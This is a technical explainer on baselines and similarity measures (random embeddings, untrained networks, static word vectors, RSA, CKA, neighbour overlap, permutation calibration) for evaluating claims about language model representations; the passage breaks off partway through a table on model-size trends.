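# Random vectors and static word embeddings as baselines for judging language model representations

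## The baselines and what each one leaves out

A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector many times before producing a prediction. Researchers study these internal vectors to find out what a model has learned. Some plot them and look for clusters. Others fit a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from the vectors, such as a word's part of speech, a city's latitude, or the emotion of a character in a story. They often conclude from such results that the model arranges words by meaning, or that it contains a map or a timeline.

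These methods nearly always find something, even when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The study had not corrected for the number of tests it ran. The paper's AI version of this experiment uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with every weight set at random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, this network still produced nominally significant correlations with positive or negative sentiment, and a probe scored above chance. Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations but does not resolve a harder case in the same paper. On 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer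 was statistically distinguishable from 100 copies with random weights. The gap did widen in the later layers.

A language model representation's score means little until it is compared with the score of a simpler representation, called the baseline, in the same analysis. The choice of baseline determines what a good score can show.

### Hidden states, static vectors and similarity matrices

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed vector for each token in a table. These vectors are the input embeddings, or layer 0. Each later layer mixes in information from the other tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. The hidden state depends on the context, so *dog* has one hidden state in "the dog barked" and another in "a hot dog stand".

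A static word embedding has no such dependence. It holds one vector per word, derived from which words occur near each other in a large body of text, and it uses that vector everywhere. Take three words in a tiny corpus and count how often each occurs near *pet*, *vet* and *payment*. Suppose *cat* gets the counts (4, 3, 0), *dog* gets (3, 4, 0) and *invoice* gets (0, 3, 4). Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

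$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

All three vectors have length 5, so the similarity of *cat* and *dog* is (4×3 + 3×4 + 0)/25 = 0.96. Doing this for every pair gives a similarity matrix.

| | cat | dog | invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| dog | 0.96 | 1 | 0.48 |
| invoice | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1 |

The counts contain no information about animals. *Cat* and *dog* have similar vectors because they appear near the same words, and *invoice* is slightly closer to *dog* than to *cat* only because this corpus mentions dogs and vets together more often than cats and vets.

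Building the same matrix from a language model requires choosing one hidden state per word. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) compared four ways to do this on 5,000 English nouns. One averages a word's hidden states over 50 sentences from a web corpus. Another takes the hidden state from a single question about the word's meaning, and the other two use the instructions of a word-association task. When a word spans several tokens, the researchers average over the tokens. They also subtract the mean vector of the whole vocabulary before computing cosines, because hidden states tend to lie in a narrow cone. This tendency, called anisotropy, raises all the cosines and hides the differences between words.

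### Baselines without learned meaning

The simplest baseline is a random embedding, a table that gives each word its own row of random numbers. *Cat* has the same row wherever it occurs, so a classifier can tell it from *dog*, but its row is no closer to the one for *dog* than to the one for *invoice*, except by chance. Arora, May and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Embeddings*, used 800-dimensional tables of this kind and found that a classifier can perform fairly well when its input gives only word identity. On a standard test of labelling names in news text, BERT's vectors scored 94.8, a static embedding (GloVe) scored 2.7 points lower, and the random table scored 9.1 points lower. The classifier was a recurrent network that reads words in order, which accounts for some of the random table's success. A random table cannot help with a word absent from the labelled examples, since nothing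 links the row for *ferret* to the row for *cat*. In all seven tasks where Arora and colleagues measured this, BERT's lead over the random table was larger on the half of the data with more rare or unseen words.

Papers also use "random embeddings" to mean a weaker baseline. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) compares BERT with a random matrix that has one row for each of 3,561 training tokens and 1,527 test tokens, with the same 768 dimensions and the same variance as the real vectors. If each row is drawn independently, two occurrences of *cat* get different vectors, so a probe learns nothing from the training vectors that it can use on the test set. That makes the matrix much easier to beat than a table that gives each word a single vector.

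A second option keeps the model's vectors but shuffles which item each one belongs to, so *cat* might receive the vector of *invoice*. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) builds its baseline this way, pairing each item's target with the embedding of another item under a random permutation. The shuffle preserves the clusters and crowding among the vectors and removes only their link to the items. Shuffling the labels has the same effect. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models hold information about who wrote a text, shuffles labels only within groups of texts from the same source, so each source keeps its mix of labels. Repeating such a shuffle many times gives a permutation null, the distribution of scores that chance alone produces.

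An untrained network has the architecture of the model under study and random weights. It is a stronger baseline than it sounds. Its random input table still gives each token a vector of its own, and its attention layers, random as they are, still blend the vectors of neighbouring tokens, so traces of the sentence reach every position. A probe can exploit all of this. To turn the comparison into a test, *Dead Salmons* builds B random copies of the network, runs the same analysis on each, and computes

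$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{copies that score at least as high as the trained model}\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the result is not significant at the 5% level if even one copy matches the trained model. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is just under 0.01.

A researcher can also keep the trained input embeddings and randomise only the layers above them, which isolates what those layers learned. *Dead Salmons* does this for Pythia-160m, a small open model, with a probe that predicts the coordinates of places from their names. The probe's R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it predicts correctly, was about 0.45 on the trained input embeddings and still about 0.38 after they had passed through a full stack of random layers. A researcher who compared the trained layers with a baseline of zero would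 wrongly attribute that 0.38 to what those layers learned.

### Baselines that keep word association

Static embeddings make a more demanding baseline than random vectors, since they already place *cat* near *dog*. To represent a name, a sentence or a whole story, a researcher averages the vectors of its words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, uses an unweighted mean, skips words missing from the embedding's vocabulary, and drops entity names with no words left. The mean discards word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector. Each word also has only one vector for all its senses, so *sharp* contributes the same numbers to "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz therefore treats the result as a floor, showing what fixed word associations can achieve without any processing of the sentence.

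A static embedding baseline can score too low for reasons that have little to do with context. Commonly used static vectors have 300 dimensions, while hidden states have thousands, and a probe's score tends to rise with the number of dimensions. Barenholtz checks for this by also compressing the hidden states to 300 dimensions. Names are another problem, because averaging the word vectors for "Paris, Texas" produces something close to the vector for the French capital. He therefore adds vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one static vector per Wikipedia article and so has a separate vector for each place or person. This baseline can score too high, because it is given the identity of the entity, whereas a language model has to infer it from the name.

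The last baseline is the model's own input embeddings. These are also fixed vectors, but they come from the model's own training, which removes differences in corpus and vocabulary. Their weakness is that many words are split into several tokens. In Barenholtz's data, 97% of names span more than one token in the Pythia models, so layer 0 at the last token of a name represents only the final fragment. Averaging the input embeddings over all tokens is fairer, and both Barenholtz and *Represented but misread* include such an average. *Represented but misread* also includes even simpler baselines, with classifiers on short character and word sequences and one on 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation. Schiekiera and colleagues exclude layer 0 from their analysis of hidden states, arguing that it reflects the identity of words more than their similarity in context.

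| Baseline | Word identity | Co-occurrence | Architecture | Word order | Context | What a win over it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled assignment | no | no | no | no | no | The vectors have some relation to the items they belong to |
| Random embedding (averaged for longer texts) | yes | no | no | no | no | Items are related, beyond being distinct |
| Untrained network | yes | no | yes | yes, scrambled | yes, through random mixing | Training added something |
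| Trained input embeddings under random layers | yes | yes | yes | yes, scrambled | yes, through random mixing | Training the upper layers added something |
| Averaged static vectors | yes | yes | no | no | no | There is more than this embedding's word associations |
| Averaged input embeddings (layer 0) | yes | yes, from the model's own training | no | no | no | The layers added something to the lookup table |

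The baselines in the table address two questions that are easy to confuse. Comparisons with random vectors, shuffles and fully untrained networks help show whether a model has any learned structure at all. A claim that a model "groups words by meaning" needs only this kind of comparison. A claim that it has built a map of the world, over and above the statistics of text, needs a comparison with static vectors, which helps show whether the model has learned more than word association. Beating random vectors doesn't support this stronger claim, because word counts from a corpus would beat them too.

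If static vectors match a language model's score on a test, the score is not evidence of anything beyond word association, but the model may still have something more that the test does not detect. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world. If the model scores higher than static vectors, the result alone does not show why, because the two differ at once in the amount of training text, the training objective, the architecture and the use of context.

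### How Word2Vec, GloVe and FastText learn their vectors

Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, learns from a prediction task. In its skip-gram version the program moves through a corpus and, for each word *w*, tries to tell the words that really occur nearby from words drawn at random. Each word has two vectors, *u* for when it is the central word and *v* for when it is a neighbour, and the score of a pair is the dot product s(w,c) = u_w · v_c. For each true neighbour *c* and a handful of random words *n*, training reduces the loss

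$$\log\left(1+e^{-s(w,c)}\right)+\sum_{n}\log\left(1+e^{s(w,n)}\right)$$

The first term shrinks as the true pair's score rises, and the second shrinks as the random pairs' scores fall. When the window contains "the vet weighed the cat", the vector of *cat* moves towards the neighbour vector of *vet* and away from those of randomly drawn words such as *treaty* and *violin*. The vector of *dog* moves in much the same way, so the two words end up close together even if they never occur in the same sentence. The other version, continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), instead predicts the middle word from the average of the surrounding words' vectors.

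GloVe, from Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning at Stanford (2014), begins with the counts themselves. It makes one pass over the corpus to record X_ij, how often word *j* occurs near word *i*, with distant neighbours counting for less. It then fits vectors and two bias terms so that dot products reproduce the logarithms of the counts:

$$\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\left(u_i\cdot v_j+a_i+b_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

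The weight f grows with the count up to a ceiling, which stops very frequent pairs from dominating, and it is zero for pairs that never occur. Word2Vec and GloVe thus both learn from co-occurrence, which alone accounts for much of the geometry of their vectors. In practice, they differ in their training corpora. The GloVe file that Barenholtz uses covers 400,000 words and comes from 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and newswire. His Word2Vec file has 3 million entries, including phrases such as *New_York*, and comes from about 100 billion tokens of Google News.

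Both methods treat a word as an indivisible symbol. *Invoice* and *invoices* are as separate at the start of training as *invoice* and *cat*. FastText, which Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, developed at Facebook, extends skip-gram by giving vectors to sequences of characters. It marks the beginning and end of a word with angle brackets and cuts out every sequence of three to six characters. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, writes out the three-character pieces of *where*: <wh, whe, her, ere and re>. The whole word <where> gets a vector too. The vector of the word is the sum over all its pieces,

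$$u_w=\sum_{g\in G_w} z_g$$

where G_w is the set of pieces and z_g the vector of piece *g*. The rest of the training is as in skip-gram.

Building vectors from pieces of words helps with rare words. A word that occurs six times in the corpus provides little data for learning its own vector, but its pieces occur in thousands of other words. Even a word that never occurs gets a vector, which is the sum of the vectors for its pieces. Bojanowski and colleagues compared the cosines between word vectors with human similarity ratings. On a set of rare English words, the correlation was 0.47, against 0.43 for plain skip-gram. On common English words there was no gain (0.71 against 0.72).

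The drawback is that spelling affects how similar two word vectors are. For *dendritic*, the nearest words in FastText are *dendrite* and *dendrites*; in plain skip-gram they are *epithelial* and *p53*, the name of a gene. Bojanowski and colleagues picked these examples by hand, but their analogy tests show a similar pattern. Adding subwords raised accuracy on German grammatical analogies from 44.5 to 56.4% but lowered accuracy on analogies of meaning from 66.5 to 62.3%. Words can also share letters without sharing meaning. *Invoice* has 22 pieces of three to six characters and shares 10 of them with *voice*, so the sums that form their vectors have many terms in common. Training can offset this through the pieces they do not share, but only if the corpus has enough examples. The effect matters for a baseline because language models also split words into fragments, so where a model's similarities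 match those of FastText, part of the match may come from spelling in both.

Whether that worry applies depends on the file, since "FastText" refers to several sets of vectors. fastText's download pages, *English word vectors*, *Word vectors for 157 languages* and *Wiki word vectors*, list the following:

| Released vectors | Training text | Subwords |
|---|---|---|
| wiki-news-300d-1M | Wikipedia 2017, the UMBC web corpus, statmt.org news (16 billion tokens) | no |
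| wiki-news-300d-1M-subword | the same | yes |
| crawl-300d-2M | Common Crawl (600 billion tokens) | no |
| crawl-300d-2M-subword | the same | yes |
| 157 languages | Common Crawl and Wikipedia | yes, length 5 only |
| 294 languages | Wikipedia | yes, as in Bojanowski and colleagues |

The four English files also differ from the 2016 method in their training objective. Mikolov, Grave and colleagues (2017), who introduced the files in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*, used CBOW with a learned weight for each position in the window. Where they included subwords, they added the average of the piece vectors to a separate vector for the word. Barenholtz used the first file in the table, which was trained without subwords, so shared spelling did not contribute to his FastText results. Schiekiera and colleagues used 300-dimensional vectors from Common Crawl, a description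 that fits both kinds of file.

### Probes and measures of similarity

A linear probe predicts a property *y* from a vector *h* as a weighted sum of its entries:

$$\hat y=w\cdot h+b$$

The researcher fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* on some items and scores the predictions on others. For categories such as parts of speech, the probe computes one such sum per category and picks the largest. A high score may mean that the probe learned the task from the labelled examples and used the vectors only to recognise words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by changing the labels while keeping the vectors the same. In its control task, each word gets a random tag and keeps it, so *cat* might be a "verb" in every sentence. A probe can solve this task only by memorising the tags. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real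 task minus accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a contextual model that preceded BERT, tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and reached 71.2% on the random tags, so its selectivity (the difference between the two) was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate on parts of speech (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With the linear probe, ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

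Other studies do without labels and compare two representations directly. The obstacle is that the 300 numbers in a FastText vector have no counterpart among the 4,096 in a hidden state. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, avoids the problem by comparing similarity matrices. As *Representational geometry* explains for brain recordings, correlating two such matrices removes any need to match the units of one system to those of the other. Neuroscientists usually work with dissimilarities, so that the diagonal of the matrix is 0, as *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes; with cosines it is 1. In either case the diagonal carries no information, and the score is the correlation of the remaining entries, each pair taken once:

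$$\mathrm{RSA}=\operatorname{corr}\left(S^{A}_{ij},\,S^{B}_{ij}\right),\quad i<j$$

Suppose a language model gives similarities of 0.80 for *cat* and *dog*, 0.10 for *cat* and *invoice*, and 0.30 for *dog* and *invoice*. Their correlation with the static values of 0.96, 0.36 and 0.48 is 0.996. If we swap the model's vectors for *dog* and *invoice*, the correlation drops to −0.84. Three words are too few to support a conclusion. Schiekiera and colleagues sample 500,000 of the 12.5 million pairs that their vocabulary allows.

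Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares tables of similarities, but builds them from dot products, so that the lengths of the vectors count as well as their directions. It centres each table so that every row and column averages zero, which gives K̄ and L̄, then multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and divides by the sizes of the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\|\bar K\|\,\|\bar L\|}$$

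CKA scores lie between 0 and 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues brought the measure into common use for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They chose it because it ignores rotation and uniform scaling but is affected by stretching some directions more than others. They proved that a measure that ignored every invertible linear transformation would be useless on small samples, because all representations get the same score once the vectors have as many independent dimensions as there are items. With 4,096-dimensional hidden states, that would rule out most word lists shorter than 4,096 words.

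Nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at the immediate surroundings of each item. For each of *n* items it takes the *k* closest others in both representations, N^A and N^B, and averages the share they have in common:

$$\mathrm{NN@}k=\frac1n\sum_{i}\frac{|N^A_k(i)\cap N^B_k(i)|}{k}$$

In the example with three words and k = 1, the nearest neighbour of *cat* and of *invoice* is *dog* in both representations, and the nearest neighbour of *dog* is *cat*, so the overlap is 1. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a hybrid that applies the arithmetic of CKA only to pairs that are mutual near neighbours in both representations. Each measure has its own chance level, which is not always zero, and the measures can disagree on the same data. Most pairs in a large vocabulary are unrelated words, and these pairs dominate RSA, so two representations can correlate well overall and still put different words next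 to *cat*.

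## What similarity scores unrelated vectors get by chance

Two tables of random numbers for the same 1,000 words, one with 300 columns and one with 4,096, have a CKA of about 0.43, although neither contains any information about the words. For the same tables, RSA averages zero and the overlap between ten-word neighbour lists is about 0.01. These chance levels follow from the geometry of random vectors in many dimensions.

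### The cosine between random vectors

Draw two vectors in *d* dimensions, with every direction equally likely, and scale both to length 1. Only the angle between them matters, so rotate the space until one of them points along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector. This coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of all *d* coordinates add up to 1 and have the same expected value, so each averages 1/d:

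$$E[\cos]=0,\qquad E[\cos^2]=\frac1d,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

The cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.058 in 300 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the angle θ between random vectors in d dimensions has a density proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2), which is very close to a normal curve from about five dimensions upwards. In 300 dimensions, 95% of random pairs therefore have cosines between −0.11 and 0.11. Because unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular by default, finding two perpendicular concept directions in a model is not notable in itself.

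Even among random vectors, the nearest one to a given vector has a higher cosine with it than a typical one does. In a random embedding for 5,000 words, *cat* can be compared with 4,999 others, and the largest of that many draws from a normal distribution is about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. In 300 dimensions, *cat* and every other word therefore have a "nearest neighbour" at a cosine of about 0.21. The table contains 12.5 million pairs, and the closest has a cosine of about 0.30, according to the law that Cai and colleagues derive for the smallest angle. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical nearest neighbour has a cosine of only about 0.06. Any table yields a list of nearest neighbours, so the list is evidence of structure only if the neighbours make sense or their cosines are well above these values.

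When sentence vectors are averages of random word vectors, sentences that share words get higher similarity scores than unrelated vectors do. Suppose two ten-word sentences have three words in common, and each word has a random vector of length 1. The three shared vectors contribute 3 to the dot product of the two sums, and each sum has a squared length of about 10, so the cosine is about 0.3. Averaged random vectors therefore reproduce any grouping of texts that comes from shared vocabulary.

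### Why unrelated words have similar hidden states

Unlike random vectors, the hidden states of unrelated words can have cosines far above zero. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the cosines between randomly chosen words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than the average random pair. Ethayarajh therefore computed the average for random pairs in each layer and subtracted it from the similarities.

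Many newer models behave the same way. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.85 at middle depth in every model tested from five families, and 0.99 or more in some layers of OPT and Qwen3. But the size of the effect depends on the model and the hidden states compared. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), the last hidden states of different prompts had an average cosine of about 0.8 in a Pythia model but only about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models.

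A simple model accounts for the high values. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) treats each hidden state as the sum of a vector μ, which all tokens in the layer share, and a random part. The random parts of two unrelated tokens are nearly perpendicular to each other and to μ, so only μ contributes to the dot product. If the random part is typically *r* times as long as μ, then

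$$\cos\approx\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+r^2\|\mu\|^2}=\frac{1}{1+r^2}$$

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives the lengths for GPT-2. The distance between the average vector for a word and the overall mean is about 0.8 times the length of that mean in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last layer. With these ratios, the formula gives cosines of 0.61 and 0.92, not far from what Ethayarajh measured.

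Averaging hidden states raises the cosines further, because it preserves μ while the random parts partly cancel. An average over *m* independent tokens has r²/m in place of r². If single tokens have an expected cosine of 0.5, averages over ten tokens have an expected cosine of 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. Longer texts therefore look more alike whatever they are about. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) averages hidden states over whole questions, and unrelated questions had cosines from 0.79 in Cohere's Aya-Expanse-8B to 0.98 in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. Including the first token of the input can raise the cosines even more. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), including it gave essentially every pair of words a cosine near 1.000, because the first token's very large vector dominated the average.

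The usual remedy is mean-centring, which subtracts the mean vector from every vector, as Schiekiera and colleagues do. Suppose *cat* is (10, 2, 1), *dog* is (10, 1, 2) and *invoice* is (10, −3, −3). The raw cosine is 0.99 for *cat* and *dog* and 0.82 for *cat* and *invoice*. The mean is (10, 0, 0), and after subtracting it the two cosines are 0.80 and −0.95. The second is negative partly because the list is so short. Centred vectors add up to zero, so the dot products between different vectors must average below zero, by 1/(n−1) of the average squared length, where n is the number of words. That fraction is a half for three words and 0.0002 for 5,000.

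Centring removes the shared direction but does not spread the vectors evenly. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) points out that shifting the mean changes the average cosine but not IsoScore, which measures how evenly a set of vectors uses its dimensions. A few directions with large variance can still dominate the cosines after centring. Whitening equalises the variances, but it also amplifies directions in which the vectors barely vary, and these may hold mostly noise.

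### Chance scores for neighbour overlap and CKA

Nearest-neighbour overlap has the simplest chance score. If two representations of *n* words are unrelated, each of the *k* neighbours of *cat* in one of them has a probability of k/(n−1) of being among its *k* neighbours in the other. The expected overlap is therefore

$$E[\mathrm{NN@}k]=\frac{k}{n-1}$$

For k = 10, the overlap expected by chance is 0.010 with 1,000 words and 0.002 with 5,000, whatever the number of dimensions. With 5,000 words, even an overlap of 0.05 between FastText and a model's hidden states would be 25 times the chance level.

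The overlap between real models also depends on the number of items, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared vision models with language models on image sets of increasing size. With *k*, the number of nearest items compared, fixed at 10, the median overlap fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. In a larger set, the ten nearest items lie closer to the target, so agreement on them tests finer distinctions. Scores were roughly stable when *k* grew in proportion to the number of items.

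CKA is more treacherous. Take two independent tables for the same *n* words, with d_x and d_y columns of standard normal numbers, and let K and L be their tables of dot products. Each diagonal entry of K is the squared length of a vector, about d_x. Each off-diagonal entry has a mean of 0 and a variance of d_x. When CKA multiplies matching entries of K and L and adds them up, the off-diagonal products cancel on average and the *n* diagonal products remain:

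$$\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}\approx n\,d_x d_y$$

The squared size of K is the sum of *n* squared diagonal entries and nearly n² squared off-diagonal ones:

$$\|K\|^2\approx n\,d_x^2+n^2 d_x=n\,d_x(n+d_x)$$

The same holds for L, and dividing gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{n\,d_x d_y}{\sqrt{n\,d_x(n+d_x)\;n\,d_y(n+d_y)}}=\sqrt{\frac{d_x d_y}{(n+d_x)(n+d_y)}}$$

Centring the tables changes this very little when *n* is large. Standard CKA thus gives two tables a higher score simply because every word is similar to itself. This self-similarity dominates the score when there are thousands of dimensions and a short word list, but matters little when there are few dimensions and many words, because the denominator then includes a huge number of off-diagonal entries.

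| Measure | 300 and 4,096 dimensions, 1,000 words | 300 and 4,096 dimensions, 5,000 words | Both 4,096 dimensions, 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Standard CKA | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Debiased CKA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RSA, off-diagonal entries only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RSA with the diagonal left in | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

These figures hold for tables of independent Gaussian numbers. Real vectors do not vary equally in all directions, and this lowers their chance CKA. Shi and colleagues give the exact average over all ways of re-pairing the items of two given representations:

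$$E[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_x\,\mathrm{PR}_y}}{n-1}$$

The participation ratio (PR) measures effective dimensions. It equals *m* if the variance is spread equally over *m* directions, and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. A Gaussian table with 4,096 columns has an effective dimension of about 804 on 1,000 words, and substituting Gaussian values like this one gives the formula above. Trained models tend to use their dimensions less evenly. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), for example, the vectors that single layers of a Llama model add to the hidden state cluster in about 500 to 800 of its 4,096 dimensions. If a table of hidden states had an effective dimension of 50 and a FastText table one of 150, their chance CKA on 1,000 words would be 0.09, compared with the Gaussian value of 0.43. Researchers should therefore estimate chance from the vectors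 themselves rather than subtract the Gaussian value from a published score.

Debiased CKA avoids the problem by leaving out the diagonal and adjusting the centring to match. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) tested it by comparing a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose with the number of columns. The formula above gives a rise from 0.07 to 0.71, and the score would approach 1 only if both matrices were very wide. Debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity at any width. Its scores also vary little by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014 on 1,000 items, according to a result in Shi and colleagues.

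The bias also affects real data. Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. When they shuffled the pictures so that the brain responses no longer matched them, standard CKA barely fell for functional MRI and did not fall at all for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. Debiased CKA was zero after shuffling. With the pictures in the correct order, it was slightly positive for functional MRI but still zero for MEG, so the apparent match between the networks and the MEG recordings did not depend on the individual pictures.

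### Which forms of RSA have a chance score of zero

RSA on the off-diagonal entries needs no such correction. Shuffling the words of one representation makes each off-diagonal entry of its similarity matrix equally likely to be paired with any off-diagonal entry of the other matrix, so the correlation averages exactly zero over all shuffles. This holds for Pearson correlation and for Spearman correlation, which replaces the entries with their ranks. In simulations of the Spearman version, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*) found that the chance score stayed near zero at every width.

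Small changes to the method can make the chance score positive. If a researcher leaves the diagonal in, both matrices have ones in the same *n* places. The expected correlation for random tables then follows the same formula as for CKA, which gives 0.43 in the first example. Another variant flattens each matrix into a vector and takes the cosine between the two vectors without subtracting their means. With anisotropic hidden states, that score is almost meaningless. If the entries of two unrelated matrices both average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the cosine is 0.36/0.37, or 0.97. Reporting the best of many layers also produces a positive chance score, even if each layer's score averages zero.

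A small positive correlation may not be significant, even though the average correlation expected by chance is zero. Each of the n words appears in n−1 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and a textbook p-value for a correlation over 12.5 million pairs can be far too small. Shuffling the words rather than the individual entries corrects this, because it moves whole rows and columns of the matrix together.

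### Calibrating a score by permutation

Gröger and colleagues turned this kind of shuffle into a general correction for similarity scores to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge, even between models trained on images and models trained on text. Raw similarity scores between vision and language models rise with model size, but larger models also differ from small ones in two ways that raise the scores even if their representations don't converge.

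Larger models have wider hidden states, and for a fixed number of items, wider representations get higher CKA by chance. Width also inflates the score of related representations. Gröger and colleagues prove that for two simple random representations with a fixed amount of shared signal, CKA on a fixed number of items approaches 1 as the width grows, however weak the signal is.

Larger models also have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, since they do not know in advance where a match will occur. Two models with two layers each give 4 comparisons, while models with 24 and 32 layers give 768. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would lie about 1 standard deviation above the mean with 4 comparisons and about 3.2 with 768. Scores from neighbouring layers are similar, which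 makes this increase smaller but doesn't remove it.

The calibration of a single score works as follows.

1. Compute the observed score *s* between the two representations.
2. Shuffle the rows of one of them and compute the score again. Repeat this K times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 repetitions.
3. Put the observed score and the K shuffled scores in order. The threshold τ is the score at position (1−α)(K+1), rounded up. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201.
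4. Compute the p-value with the same formula as for untrained networks, counting shuffled scores instead of random copies.
5. Rescale the score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose two comparisons both give a CKA of 0.85. If the threshold is 0.44 for one pair of models and 0.81 for a wider pair, the calibrated scores are 0.73 and 0.21.

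When the reported score is the highest across layers, each shuffled score must be too. Each repetition shuffles all layers of one model in the same way, recomputes every comparison between layers, and keeps the highest score. In a simulation with up to 128 layers of pure noise per model, this removed the inflation that comes from picking the highest score, but calibrating each comparison separately and then taking the highest did not.

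### Whether models converge

Gröger and colleagues applied the procedure to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. They ranked the language models by capability and correlated that ranking with the similarity scores. For standard CKA, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well a rotation can fit one set of vectors onto the other, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap with k = 10, it hardly changed (0.85 against 0.84). The researchers conclude that more capable models increasingly place the same items close to each other, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

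The agreement on neighbours does not extend to distances. Gröger and colleagues also used a version of CKA that gives weight only to pairs of items very close together, and after calibration its scores were about zero. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in more than scale, since CKA depends on the sizes of the similarities and neighbour overlap only on which items are nearest. Comparing the two measures therefore does not isolate the difference between global and local structure.

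In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the calibration procedure can remove a real trend when it uses the maximum over layers. The threshold then depends on the highest chance score in any layer. Chance scores are highest in the layers with the largest effective dimension, and these need not be the layers where two models match best.

In an invented example, a small model has one layer with a CKA of 0.40 and a chance level of 0.10, and another with a CKA of 0.25 and a chance level of 0.20. The maximum is 0.40, the threshold is about 0.20, and the calibrated score is 0.25. In a larger model, the first layer's CKA rises to 0.45 with the same chance level. The second layer has a much larger effective dimension, with a CKA of 0.42 and a chance level of 0.40, which raises the threshold to about 0.40. The calibrated score drops to 0.08, even though the best-matching layer has improved.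 Neighbour overlap does not have this problem, because its chance level is k/(n−1) in every layer.

Shi and colleagues tested the argument on four families of language models, using the rank correlation between a model's size and its highest CKA with vision models.

| Language models | Trend in highest CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters | 0.89 | −0.02 |
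| LLaMA-1, 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
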